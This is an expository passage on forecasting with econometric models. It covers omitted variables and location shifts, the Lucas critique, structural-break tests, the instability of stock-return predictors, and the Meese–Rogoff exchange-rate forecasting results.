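The simulation's main limitation is that Hendry and Mizon never moved the mean of the omitted variable, z, the one change that makes the omission matter. The simulation therefore supports the claim that omitting a variable with a steady mean does not cause forecast failure, but it does not test how much a forecaster gains from including a variable whose mean has jumped.

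### Knowing the variable in time

In practice, forecasters usually have to predict z before they can use it to forecast y. Hendry and Mizon found that including z then reduces the bias only if the forecast of z is closer to z's new mean than the old mean is. Leaving z out has the same effect as assuming it stays at its old mean.

Suppose again that the mean of z rises from 10 to 12 and that z has a coefficient of 1. Leaving z out makes the forecasts of y too low by 2. If a forecaster includes z and expects it to average 11, the forecasts will be too low by 1. If the forecaster expects 10, they will be too low by 2, the same as if z were left out. If the forecaster notices that z is rising, overreacts and expects 15, they will be too high by 3, which is worse than leaving z out.

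Adding freight costs to the wheat model would have explained the rise in the wheat price afterwards. But a forecaster who didn't expect freight costs to double would have entered the old costs into the larger model and still missed the first jump. In *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, Hendry and Mizon argue that a variable that explains past shifts improves forecasts only if its own shifts can be forecast.

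Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, calculated how much leaving out a variable affects forecast error. Their model has two explanatory variables and 50 observations, and the mean of the second variable jumps by four standard deviations. Each figure in the table is the average squared error without the second variable divided by the average squared error with it, so a figure above 1 means that the variable is worth including. The columns differ in the size of that variable's true coefficient relative to its standard error, the typical error in estimating the coefficient.

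| When the mean jumps | What the forecaster uses for future values | No true effect | Effect of one standard error | Effect of four standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | True values | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| In the forecast period | True values | 0.71 | 1.01 | 5.58 |
| In the forecast period | Old averages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| In the forecast period | Latest values | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
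| One period earlier | Old averages | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| One period earlier | Latest values | 0.87 | 0.99 | 2.08 |

Leaving out a strong variable makes the average squared error more than five times as large if the forecaster knows the variable's true future value, but makes no difference if the forecaster has only the old average. One period after the jump, the latest value already includes it, and leaving out the strong variable doubles the average squared error.

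In a larger simulation with fifteen candidate variables, Castle and colleagues also tried forecasting from the true equation, which no real forecaster has. In one setting, eight of the variables mattered and the means of all eight jumped. The average squared error was 1.55 when the forecaster knew the variables' future values and 17.56 when the forecaster used their old averages instead. A period later, forecasts based on the old averages had an average squared error of 39.5, against 2.53 for forecasts based on the variables' latest values and changes. The true equation gave the smallest errors in every setting when the future values were known, but in only 4 of 14 settings when the forecaster had to forecast the explanatory variables.

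A predictive regression relates next month's return to something already observable this month, so the forecaster doesn't need to forecast z for the first month ahead. Forecasting the return for the month after that, or the price a year from now, still requires a forecast of z. Economic statistics that come out weeks late cause a milder form of the same problem.

### Estimating the coefficient well enough

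Including an influential variable can make forecasts worse if the forecaster has too little data to estimate its effect. Let T be the number of observations and ψ the true coefficient divided by its standard error. Castle and colleagues show that, without structural breaks, estimating one more coefficient raises the average squared error by about 1/T of the shock variance, while leaving the variable out raises it by about ψ²/T of that variance. Including the variable therefore lowers the average squared error when ψ is greater than 1. This threshold does not depend on how closely the variable is correlated with the others in the model, because the standard error already reflects that correlation.

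Nobody can observe ψ directly, so the practical rule is to keep the variable if the square of its t-statistic (the estimated coefficient divided by its estimated standard error) is more than 2. This corresponds to a significance level of about 16%, which is looser than the 5% researchers normally use.

Meeting even this loose standard takes a lot of data when forecasting monthly returns. If a variable has a true R² of 0.5%, ψ² is about 0.005 times the number of months, so it reaches 1 after about 200 months, or nearly 17 years. Until then, a forecaster who includes the variable will do worse on average than one who ignores it, even though it predicts returns and its coefficient never changes. After 400 months, including it will capture about half of the 0.5%, and estimation error will still offset the rest. A forecaster can therefore sensibly leave out an influential variable because the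 history is too short.

The first column of the table shows the opposite mistake, including a variable that has no effect. In this example, its estimated coefficient will typically differ from zero by about 0.16. This is harmless until the variable's mean jumps by 4, which wrongly moves the forecast by about 0.65 and raises the average squared error by about 40%. The published version of *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* (2021) reports that when only irrelevant variables shifted, a plain autoregressive model of y was almost always the best choice. Someone who responds to a bad forecast by adding every variable that might matter takes this risk with each one.

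Even if a model correctly includes two variables, its forecasts can become less accurate when the variables stop moving together. Suppose the variables are two interest rates whose difference has hardly varied. The data then give a good estimate of the effect of both rates rising together, but a very poor one of the effect of one rising without the other. Hendry shows that this is harmless as long as the rates keep moving together, but increases forecast errors if they separate. In an example with 100 observations, the variance of one such difference rises from 0.001 to 0.1, and this alone doubles the variance of the forecast errors, with every true coefficient unchanged. So adding z to a model of y and x does not fully protect a forecast against a change in the link between x and z.

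### When the cause itself changes

So far the coefficients of the larger model have mostly stayed put. Hendry gives an example in which they don't. National output depends on the exchange rate, E, for the first part of the sample, and then stops responding to it and depends on another variable, R. A careful forecaster includes both. But a regression over the whole sample blends the two periods, and if the switch came after 80 of 100 observations, it still gives E about 64% of its old coefficient and R only about 36% of its proper one. (The old weight is less than 80% because both variables follow random walks, and their later, more widely spread values count for more.)

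If both true coefficients are 1, E is 20 and R is 10, output now averages 10, but the model forecasts 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 10 = 16.4. The no-change forecast, which uses neither variable, is right on average but noisy, so Hendry claims only that it has less bias, not that its squared error is always smaller. He shows that a model with the right causes in it need not forecast better than one without them when the model is wrong and the economy changes. It does forecast better if it is correct, or if it is incomplete but nothing changes.

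### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that a model's coefficients should be expected to change when policy does. The equations in an economic model summarise the decisions of households, companies and investors, and those decisions depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government and the central bank to do. If the authorities start to behave differently, people will revise their expectations and change their decisions. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

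One of his examples is the relation between inflation and output. Suppose companies produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, so that

output relative to trend = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If inflation has averaged 2% and people expect 2%, an economist will find that output relative to trend, in percent, equals 0.5 × inflation − 1. The relation may hold for decades. In a year of 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. If the government then decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently, the economist forecasts that output will stay 1% above trend. But once people expect 4%, output returns to trend. The equation's constant has moved from −1 to −2, so every later forecast is 1 percentage point too high. The model included actual inflation, whose value was known, but left out expected inflation. Lucas adds that the 0.5 can also change, because companies respond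 less to a rise in their own prices when the general price level becomes more erratic.

In this example, the policy change caused a location shift. *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure* (Castle, Hendry and Martinez, 2016) argues that most policy regime changes involve such a shift.

Lucas aimed his argument at the use of models to compare long-run policies. He called it "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, because people mostly adapt slowly and forecasters can adjust their equations as they go. But he pointed to cases where behaviour changes at once. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people will cut their saving more than their spending, and the share of after-tax income that they spend will jump.

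Financial markets can adjust quickly too. Suppose the two-year interest rate is the average of this year's short-term rate and the short-term rate investors expect next year. If investors expect a fifth of any rise in the short-term rate to last into next year, a one-percentage-point rise lifts the two-year rate by (1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.6 points. The central bank then announces that it will change rates rarely and reverse changes slowly, so investors now expect nine-tenths of a rise to last. The same rise then lifts the two-year rate by 0.95 points, and the price of a two-year bond with no interest payments falls by about 1.9% instead of 1.2%.

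A forecaster would wrongly predict the effect of a one-point rise on bond prices even if the model included the central bank's interest rate. Investors still set the two-year rate as they did before, but the central bank has changed how it decides on its own rate. Past interest rates contain little information about a new rule until the bank has followed it for some time.

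## Have the relations used to predict stock returns been stable?

If people change their behaviour when policy or the economy changes, the coefficients in a regression that predicts stock returns should change too. US stock market records are useful for checking this because they go back to 1871. Economists have tested the coefficients for breaks and calculated how well the regressions would have forecast returns. Most of the regressions show breaks and would have forecast poorly. A change in the underlying relation is one possible reason, but some of these relations may never have existed outside the data in which researchers found them.

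### Testing for a break

Suppose an analyst suspects that the relation between interest rates and stock returns changed in 1951, when the Federal Reserve stopped holding down the government's borrowing costs. The analyst fits one regression to all the data, then one to the years before 1951 and another to the years after. The two separate regressions will always fit at least as well as the single one, because they have twice as many coefficients. The Chow test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

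F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (T − 2k)].

Here S is the sum of squared errors from the single regression, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the separate ones, k is the number of coefficients in each regression and T is the number of observations. Suppose there are 100 observations and each regression has an intercept and one slope, so k is 2. If S is 1,000, S₁ is 400 and S₂ is 520, then F is (80/2) / (920/96), or about 4.2. If the coefficients never changed, F would exceed 3.1 only 5% of the time, so the analyst concludes that there was a break.

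Statistical software often runs a closely related test within a single regression. Stata's *estat sbknown*, for example, tests the hypothesis that no coefficient changes after the chosen date. An analyst can also let only some coefficients change, which Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, calls a partial break.

The threshold of 3.1 is valid only if the analyst chose 1951 without looking at the data. Even then, Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date. If the relation changed in 1960, splitting the sample at 1951 will also improve the fit.

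An analyst who doesn't know the date can calculate F for every possible date and take the largest value. Analysts usually skip dates in the first and last 15% of the sample so that there are enough observations on both sides. The largest of many F statistics will often be above 3.1 even when the coefficients haven't changed, so the 5% threshold for two coefficients rises to about 5.9. An F of 4.2 is therefore significant for a date chosen in advance, but not if it is the largest value found in a search. A value above 5.9 doesn't prove that the change was sudden, because a slow drift in the coefficients can also produce one.

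These thresholds are also valid only if the variability of the data stays roughly constant, and the stock market was far more turbulent in the 1930s than in the 1950s. Boldea and Hall recommend that analysts simulate their own thresholds. The analyst fits the regression without a break, multiplies each error at random by +1 or −1, adds the errors back to the fitted values and recalculates the largest F. Repeating this 400 or 1,000 times shows how large F tends to get when the coefficients are constant but turbulence varies as it did in the real data.

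In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their procedure first tests for any break. If it finds one, the analyst tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops when a test finds no further break or the count reaches a maximum, usually five. Because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, Boldea and Hall suggest using a 1% significance level for each. A test for a single break can miss a coefficient that rises and later returns to its old value, so Bai and Perron also devised a test of no breaks against any number up to the maximum.

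If each regime has to cover at least 15% of a 78-year sample, no regime can be shorter than about twelve years. The procedure therefore can't date a break in the last decade, the break a forecaster would most like to know about.

### Breaks in most of the regressions

Rapach and Wohar (2006), in *Structural Breaks and Predictive Regression Models of Aggregate U.S. Stock Returns*, applied these methods to quarterly, inflation-adjusted stock returns from the postwar period. They tested eight financial variables that earlier research had found useful, each in its own regression. For the S&P 500, an index of large companies, they found strong evidence of breaks in five of the eight regressions and some evidence in the other three. For an index that gives every company the same weight, they found evidence of breaks in only four. The variables' ability to predict returns differed markedly before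 and after the breaks.

All eight regressions are fitted to the same returns, so their results are not independent. A single unusual episode, such as the crash of 1973–74 and the rebound that followed, could change the estimated relations in several of them at once.

*How Stable are Financial Prediction Models* covers 18 national stock markets and a large set of US portfolios sorted by company size and industry. The predictors were the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate, the term spread (long-term minus short-term interest rates) and the default premium (the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds). The vast majority of portfolios had breaks in the coefficients. In the United States, these breaks fell most often in 1966, 1974, 1983 and 1990, and they did not always involve the same coefficients. The 1966 and 1974 breaks came from the Treasury bill rate and the default premium, while the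 1990 break came from the dividend yield and the default premium. Returns were less predictable after the latest break, though many predictors stayed significant. Paye and Timmermann (2006), in *Instability of return prediction models*, also found breaks in regressions of this kind.

The 1974 break comes just after the first oil shock, and the 1983 break comes just after the Federal Reserve's campaign against high inflation, which is roughly what we would expect from the Lucas critique. But this timing is weak evidence about the cause, because almost any year since 1960 is close to some important event.

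### A lower normal dividend yield

The earlier example of a market whose normal valuation rises from 15 to 25 times earnings resembles a real case. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2006), in *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, regressed annual US stock returns on the previous year's dividend-price ratio, both in logarithms. A slope of 0.235 means that when the ratio is 10% above its average, the next year's return is about 2.3 percentage points higher.

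| Period | Slope |
|---|---|
| 1927–2004 | 0.09 |
| 1927–1991 | 0.24 |
| 1992–2004 | 0.24 |
| 1927–1954 | 0.51 |
| 1955–1994 | 0.38 |
| 1995–2004 | 0.53 |

The slope for the whole period is much lower than the slope for any part of it. This can happen when the normal level of the ratio has shifted. The next table uses invented numbers. Dividend yields average 4% in one era and 2% in an equally long second era, while returns average 8% in both.

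| Era | Dividend yield | Average return in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 12% |
| First | 3% | 4% |
| Second | 3% | 12% |
| Second | 1% | 4% |

In each era, an extra point of dividend yield adds 4 points to the next year's return. But a regression on all four rows gives a slope of only 2, because a yield of 3% was low in the first era and high in the second. For a yield of 3%, the regression forecasts a return of 8%, which is 4 points too high in the first era and 4 points too low in the second.

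In a steady state, the dividend yield equals the return that investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. The normal yield can fall because dividends start to grow faster or because investors accept a lower return. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh say that new technology may have raised dividend growth, and that tax changes, a calmer economy and wider share ownership may have lowered the required return. Another possible reason is that companies began to return more cash by buying back shares, which dividends don't include. However, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh found similar instability after accounting for buybacks.

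They estimated that the ratio's mean shifted either once, in the early 1990s, or twice, around 1954 and 1994. When they measured the ratio relative to the mean of its own era, the slope for the whole period rose from 0.09 to 0.24 with one shift and to 0.46 with two, and it varied much less over time. A Chow test also rejected the hypothesis of no break in 1991 at the 4% level, but they had chosen that date after studying the ratio in the same data, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than 4% suggests.

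Hindsight also accounts for part of the higher slope. If the ratio starts an era above that era's average, it has to fall below it at some point, and it usually falls because prices rise. So a high ratio, measured against an average that nobody knew at the time, can seem to predict high returns even if it doesn't. This bias is larger in short samples. In Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh's simulations, it is about 0.02 for the full 78 years. If the bias is inversely proportional to sample length, it would be about 0.13 for the thirteen years after 1991, which is more than half of the estimated slope.

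### Why the correction failed in real time

Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh then repeated the exercise, estimating the dates of the shifts and the new means only from data an investor would have had at the time. The corrected ratio predicted returns better than the uncorrected one, but slightly worse than a benchmark that treats returns as unpredictable.

To find out why, they gave the investor the mean of each era and left only the timing of the shifts to work out. The forecasts then beat the benchmark and were almost as good as forecasts made with the true dates. The investor could recognise a shift soon enough, but could not tell how large it was. Two or three years after a shift, the estimate of the new mean rests on two or three annual values of a ratio that moves slowly, so they contain little more information than a single value would. An investor in 1996 could see that dividend yields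 were unusually low, but not whether the new normal was 3%, 2% or 1%.

The shifts may have been gradual. Calonaci, Kapetanios and Price (2022) argue that there is no clear reason why the mean should move in a few large steps, and they let it drift smoothly. Their version tended to predict returns better than one with a few sudden shifts. The investor's difficulty remains even if the mean drifts, because the latest part of the drift has the least data behind it.

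### The forecasting record

Welch and Goyal began the most extensive check on these regressions by putting 17 well-known predictors through the same tests. To allow for chance, they simulated 10,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable but the predictor moved as slowly as the real one. Most predictors were no longer significant even in the data used to fit them. Those that had once looked significant often did so because of the years up to 1975, especially the oil shock of 1973–75.

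Critics objected that out-of-sample tests waste data and so can miss a real relation. Welch and Goyal agreed that this is true if the model is correct and stable, but replied that the test is meant to find out whether it is. The forecasts were worst late in the sample. If a shortage of data had been the main problem, they should have been worst early on, when the coefficients were estimated from the fewest observations.

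*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested the 17 variables and 29 newer ones from 26 papers published after the first study, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. A small number still did reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

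*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov) gives figures for each variable with data to 2020, and the table shows four of them. If a relation is stable, the predictor's coefficient should be similar in both halves of the sample. A t-statistic above about 2 in absolute value is significant at the 5% level.

| Predictor | Forecast period | t-statistic | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
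|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment relative to capital | Quarter | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 3.90% | 2.26% |
| Consumer spending relative to its trend | Quarter | −3.57 | −1.84 | −1.57 | 4.30% | −1.17% |
| Consumption relative to wealth and income | Quarter | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | 0.17% | −11.57% |
| Variance risk premium | Month | 0.12 | 1.03 | −0.08 | 0.03% | −8.88% |

Business investment is the one predictor that survived. High investment predicts low stock returns in the next quarter, and the coefficient has kept its sign, though it is less than half as large in the second half. Using Campbell and Thompson's formula and long-run Sharpe ratio, a quarterly R² of 2.26% would raise an investor's expected excess return by about two-thirds. But in practice this variable failed to beat simply holding stocks in three of four trading strategies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's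 *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, an account of the working paper.

Consumer spending has the larger in-sample R² and the steadier coefficient, yet its forecasts were worse than the historical average. A forecaster in the middle of the sample had to estimate the coefficient from fewer years than the full sample covers.

The ratio of consumption to wealth and income, known as cay, was once among the most celebrated predictors. Its inventors combined three series using weights estimated from the whole sample, so its value for 1970 depended partly on data from the 1990s. Welch and Goyal therefore also tested a version that used only past data. Campbell and Thompson reported that cay had done better out of sample in earlier drafts of their article, before government statisticians revised the underlying data in 2003 and a few more years of returns were added.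 By 2020, its coefficient had opposite signs in the two halves of the sample.

The variance risk premium compares the volatility implied by option prices with the volatility that actually occurs. UCLA Anderson Review notes that the paper introducing it was the most cited of those retested. The premium failed the statistical tests and all four trading strategies. Of the 46 variables in the working paper, only five still predicted returns at a statistically significant level, and none of those five significantly outperformed holding stocks.

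### A defence of predictability

Campbell and Thompson accept that the ordinary regressions forecast badly, but argue that no sensible investor would have used them unchanged. In the early 1930s, for example, shares were very cheap relative to earnings, but the regression's coefficient, estimated from a short history, implied that cheap shares lead to low returns. The regression therefore forecast that stocks would do worse than safe debt. An investor who found that implausible would have ignored the coefficient.

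They turned this judgment into two rules, setting a coefficient to zero if it had the wrong sign and the forecast equity premium to zero if it was negative. These rules never made the forecasts worse and almost always improved them.

For valuation ratios, they went further and replaced the estimated coefficients with ones derived from theory. Suppose the dividend yield is 3%, companies pay out half their earnings, and they earn 8% a year on shareholders' capital after inflation. Reinvesting the other half makes dividends grow by 4% a year, so the expected return is 3% + 4% = 7%. Subtracting a typical interest rate after inflation, say 2%, leaves an equity premium of 5%. The monthly out-of-sample R² of the various valuation ratios ranged from −0.66% to 0.32% with freely estimated coefficients, and from 0.24% to 0.97% with the coefficients fixed by theory.

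The theory behind these forecasts assumes a steady state that no real economy is in. But because the theory fixes the coefficient, noise in a short sample can't affect it, and Campbell and Thompson found that this advantage outweighed the error in the theory. A break in the past data also can't distort the coefficient as it can a fitted slope, although the forecast still depends on historical averages of payouts and profits that may be out of date.

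Hindsight may have helped here as well. Campbell and Thompson took the "expected" sign of each coefficient from the full sample, which an investor in 1935 didn't have, although theory would often have suggested the same sign. They also wrote after two decades of debate about which ratios work. The improvement over the historical average was smallest in the last period of their data, 1980–2005, but the ratios based on earnings still beat the average in monthly forecasts.

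Welch and Goyal and their critics disagree more about what kind of investor to assume than about the data. Welch and Goyal test how much an investor would have earned by following a regression mechanically. Campbell and Thompson find that an investor who also used some economic theory could have earned a small gain.

### Breaks, chance or competition

A variable that predicted returns in old data may fail in new data because its relation to returns has changed, which is a true break. The original result may also have been luck, or investors may have learned about the pattern and traded on it until it disappeared. The date when the failure begins can help distinguish these explanations. A lucky result should fail as soon as the data used to find it end, a pattern that investors trade on should fade after publication, and a true break can come at any time.

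Some evidence supports the trading explanation. Rossi cites a 1999 study by Sullivan, Timmermann and White in which some stock-trading rules stopped working shortly after publication. UCLA Anderson Review notes that the variables that survived the retest were the least cited, so fewer investors may have known about them. But this comparison involves only a few variables, and researchers tend to cite the most impressive results, which are the most likely to have benefited from luck.

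The timing counts against trading as the main explanation for the older variables. Welch and Goyal found that by 2005 most models had performed poorly for more than thirty years, so the poor performance began around 1975. Most of the academic papers that popularized valuation ratios as predictors appeared later, in the 1980s, although value investors had used similar ratios since the 1930s. Business investment did the opposite of what the trading explanation predicts. It was introduced as a predictor in 1991, did poorly from 1975 to 1998 and has done better since.

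Researchers test many variables and publish the ones that work, so chance explains more of the published results than one might expect. If they test 20 useless variables that are independent of one another, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A variable chosen this way can also produce a false structural break. Suppose a variable's true coefficient was always zero, but a researcher picked it because it happened to fit the years before 1975 well. A later test will find a strong relation before 1975 and none afterwards, even though nothing in the market changed.

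The retest lends some support to this view. For most variables, the years added since the original studies were only a small part of the data. Suppose a variable had a t-statistic of 2.5 after 50 years, and ten more years of data are added. If the relation is real and continues at the same strength, the variable has only about a 3% chance of losing its significance at the 5% level. If it has no predictive power in the new years, the chance is about 22%, or about 45% if its t-statistic was originally 2.2. More than a third of the newer variables had lost their significance, far more than one would expect if most of them were real and stable. This rough calculation can't separate chance from the other explanations, because a relation that was real but ended with the original sample would produce the same result.

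True breaks are most convincing as an explanation for the dividend-price ratio, since there are plausible economic reasons for its normal level to have fallen, but they are less convincing as a general explanation. Yin (2019), in *Out-of-sample equity premium prediction in the presence of structural breaks*, re-estimated the Welch and Goyal models with a method that weights past observations to allow for possible breaks. Some models improved, and the one based on stock market variance consistently beat the historical average. But Yin concluded that unstable coefficients alone could not fully explain why so many of the variables forecast poorly. This doesn't show that breaks are rare, because after a break a forecaster still has to estimate the new relation from few data, as with the dividend-price ratio.

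A predictor may also just be in a long period of poor performance, which Campbell and Thompson showed is normal even for genuine predictors. This explanation is more plausible for one variable over one decade than for dozens of variables, although one unusual period in the market can weaken many of them at once.

### A break is not the same as a bad forecast

Even if an economist could be certain that a coefficient had changed, it wouldn't follow that the forecasts had become worse.

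A simplified version of one of Rossi's examples shows why breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. The return, measured relative to its average, is βx plus a shock with a variance of 199. The forecaster's model uses a coefficient of 1, and the benchmark always forecasts zero.

| Situation | True β | Variance of x | Benchmark's average squared error | Model's average squared error | Out-of-sample R² |
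|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 200 | 199 | 0.50% |
| β falls and x varies more | 0.75 | 2 | 200.1 | 199.1 | 0.50% |
| β is constant and x varies less | 1 | 0.1 | 199.1 | 199 | 0.05% |
| β is constant and x varies more | 1 | 4 | 203 | 199 | 1.97% |

In the second row, the true coefficient has fallen by a quarter, but the model's advantage over the benchmark is the same as before. The model still uses the old coefficient, which is now too high and makes its forecasts less accurate, but x also varies more and so accounts for more of the return. In the last two rows, the model remains exactly right, yet its R² falls to a tenth of its earlier value in one and almost quadruples in the other. An interest rate that a central bank holds near zero for years will predict little in those years, even if stocks would respond to a change in it as before.

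Rossi therefore advises forecasters to track a model's errors over time instead of testing its coefficients. One way to do this is the fluctuation test, which she and Raffaella Giacomini developed. The forecaster compares the squared errors of the model and the benchmark in a moving window and calculates a t-statistic for the difference in each window. The largest t-statistic must exceed a threshold that is higher than usual, for the same reason as in the search for a break date. By this test, the default premium predicted the equity premium better than the historical average only at times, mainly in the 1950s and 1960s, and the term spread never did.

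Rapach and Wohar's five strong breaks show that the fitted relations were unstable, but not that forecasts based on them got worse. Consumer spending relative to trend forecast poorly even though its coefficients were similar in both halves of the sample.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Giacomini and Rossi also developed a test for what they call a forecast breakdown, when a model's out-of-sample errors are significantly larger than its in-sample errors. At each date, the forecaster fits the model, calculates its average squared error on the data used to fit it, and subtracts this from the squared error of the next forecast. The forecaster then averages these differences over many dates and tests whether the average is significantly above zero.

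A forecasting model can break down even when its coefficients are stable. Least squares fits some of the noise in the sample, so the next forecast will usually be a little less accurate than the fit even if nothing changes, and the gap is larger when the model has many variables. Rossi lists this overfitting and errors in estimating the coefficients among the causes, along with unstable parameters. A rise in market volatility can also cause a breakdown.

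For stock returns, the test can easily miss the loss of a useful predictor. Suppose monthly returns have a standard deviation of 5.5%, and a variable with a true R² of 0.5% stops predicting them. If a forecaster keeps using it, the average squared error will rise by about 0.5%. Even if the earlier error were known exactly, that increase would reach two standard errors only after about 26,000 years of monthly data.

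Comparing the model with the historical average works much better, because both forecasts miss an unexpected return by almost the same amount and most of the noise cancels out. The forecaster would then need about 265 years to show that the model had become worse than the average.

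## Do economic variables help to forecast exchange rates?

Economic models of exchange rates failed their first serious test. In the 1970s, economists built models that explained a currency's value by money supplies, incomes, interest rates and trade, and these models fitted past data well. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested them on data that had not been used to fit them. They even gave the models the actual future values of the economic variables, which no real forecaster has, but simply predicting that the exchange rate would not change was still about as accurate or better. Economists have argued ever since about whether this shows that the models were wrong.

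### The 1983 test

The data were monthly and ran from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Meese and Rogoff forecast the dollar's exchange rate against the German mark, the Japanese yen and the British pound, as well as an average against ten currencies weighted by trade. They tested three economic models, all versions of one equation:

s = a₀ + a₁(m − m*) + a₂(y − y*) + a₃(r − r*) + a₄(π − π*) + a₅TB + a₆TB* + u.

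Here s is the logarithm of the dollar price of the foreign currency, so a change of 0.01 is about 1%. The variables m and y are the logarithms of the money supply and real income, r is the short-term interest rate, π is expected long-run inflation, TB is the accumulated trade balance, and u is the unexplained remainder. An asterisk marks a foreign variable.

The simplest model, which economists associate with Jacob Frenkel and John Bilson, uses only money, income and interest rates. It assumes that prices adjust at once, so a dollar always buys the same amount of goods in both countries. The model of Rudiger Dornbusch and Jeffrey Frankel lets prices adjust slowly and adds expected inflation. Peter Hooper and John Morton's model also adds trade balances. In all three, a₁ should be 1, so if the American money supply grows by 1% relative to the German one, the mark should rise by 1%.

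Meese and Rogoff also tested models with little or no economic theory, including univariate models of the exchange rate, a random walk with drift, and a vector autoregression, which forecasts each variable from the past values of all the variables. They also tested the forward rate, the price traders agree on today for currency they will exchange later, as a forecast.

They first fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added December's data, refitted the models and made new forecasts, and repeated this each month to the end of the data. They called these rolling regressions, but they describe only adding months, which would make the estimation window expand.

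Meese and Rogoff used economic models to forecast the mark twelve months ahead, but entered the actual money supplies, incomes and interest rates from twelve months later. They wanted to rule out the defence that the models were sound and only their explanatory variables were hard to predict. They also added part of each model's latest error to its next forecast, because the errors tended to persist. Without this adjustment, the models did much worse.

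The table shows the typical errors, roughly in per cent, for a version that uses price levels instead of money supplies. The original version gave similar results.

| Currency against the dollar | Months ahead | No-change forecast | Frenkel–Bilson | Dornbusch–Frankel | Hooper–Morton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| Mark | 12 | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Yen | 1 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 4.42 | 4.18 |
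| Yen | 12 | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| Pound | 1 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.78 | 2.94 |
| Pound | 12 | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |

For the mark, the Dornbusch–Frankel model has an out-of-sample R² of −42% at one month and −69% at twelve months. The univariate models and the vector autoregression didn't generally beat the no-change forecast either.

In a few cases, a model did beat the no-change forecast. For the yen against the mark, the Dornbusch–Frankel model had a typical error of 16.0% at twelve months, compared with 19.4% for the no-change forecast. But Meese and Rogoff tried so many combinations of model, currency and horizon that a few would probably do better by chance. The forecasts also covered less than five years, which leaves only four separate twelve-month periods. The no-change forecast was also poor, with a typical error of 18% for the yen a year ahead. Meese and Rogoff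 therefore claimed only that the models did no better than a random walk, not that they had proved exchange rates follow one.

The models forecast consistently too high or too low unless they were adjusted for persistent errors. With that adjustment, their average errors were small. A location shift would produce this pattern, as would a missing variable whose mean had moved. Carrying the latest error forward removes much of the resulting bias.

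### Bad estimates or a wrong model?

Even if the equation was right, four to eight years of data might have been too little to estimate its coefficients. In *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested this by taking the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research and estimating only the constant.

Since that research didn't agree on exact values, they tried a range. For the Frenkel–Bilson model, they combined five possible effects of income, five of interest rates and six degrees of persistence in the errors to make 150 versions. The other two models had 330 and 660 versions. At horizons under twelve months, none of these 1,140 versions beat the no-change forecast for the mark, the yen or the pound. The models' forecasts again used the actual future values of the economic variables.

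The models did better at longer horizons. Three years ahead, the best versions of the two larger models had errors about half those of the no-change forecast. But the best coefficients at one horizon were often not the best at another, and Meese and Rogoff could identify them only after seeing the results. When they replaced the actual future values with predictions from a vector autoregression, more than 90% of the versions of the Dornbusch–Frankel model failed at every horizon for the pound and the yen.

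This makes poor estimates an unlikely explanation for the failure at short horizons. Meese and Rogoff suspected that the problem lay in the part of the models that relates the demand for money to income and interest rates. Its constant term failed stability tests at four dates, including October 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed how it controlled the money supply. Replacing money with prices, as in the table, should have avoided this problem, but it didn't help. They also considered volatile risk premiums (the extra return that investors demand for holding a riskier currency) and poor measures of expected inflation, but reached no firm conclusion.

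They also pointed out that unstable coefficients are in a sense equivalent to omitted variables. A model whose constant changes in October 1979 is the same as a stable model that lacks a variable equal to 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. So we can't tell from the test whether the relations changed or the models left something out.

### Why a true model can produce a near-random walk

In 2005, Charles Engel and Kenneth West offered a different explanation, in which the models could be right and still lose. Engel, Mark and West (2008), in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, set out the argument. In many economic models, the exchange rate depends partly on current conditions and partly on what traders expect it to be next:

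sₜ = (1 − b)xₜ + bEₜsₜ₊₁.

Here x combines the economic variables, such as relative money supplies and incomes, Eₜ means the expectation at date t, and b is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Next period's rate will depend in the same way on the period after it. Substituting again and again gives

sₜ = (1 − b)(xₜ + bEₜxₜ₊₁ + b²Eₜxₜ₊₂ + …).

This is a present-value equation, like the one that values a share by its future dividends. Engel and colleagues consider 0.9 per quarter a conservatively low value for b. At that value, current conditions get a weight of 10%, and conditions two or more years away get a combined 43%.

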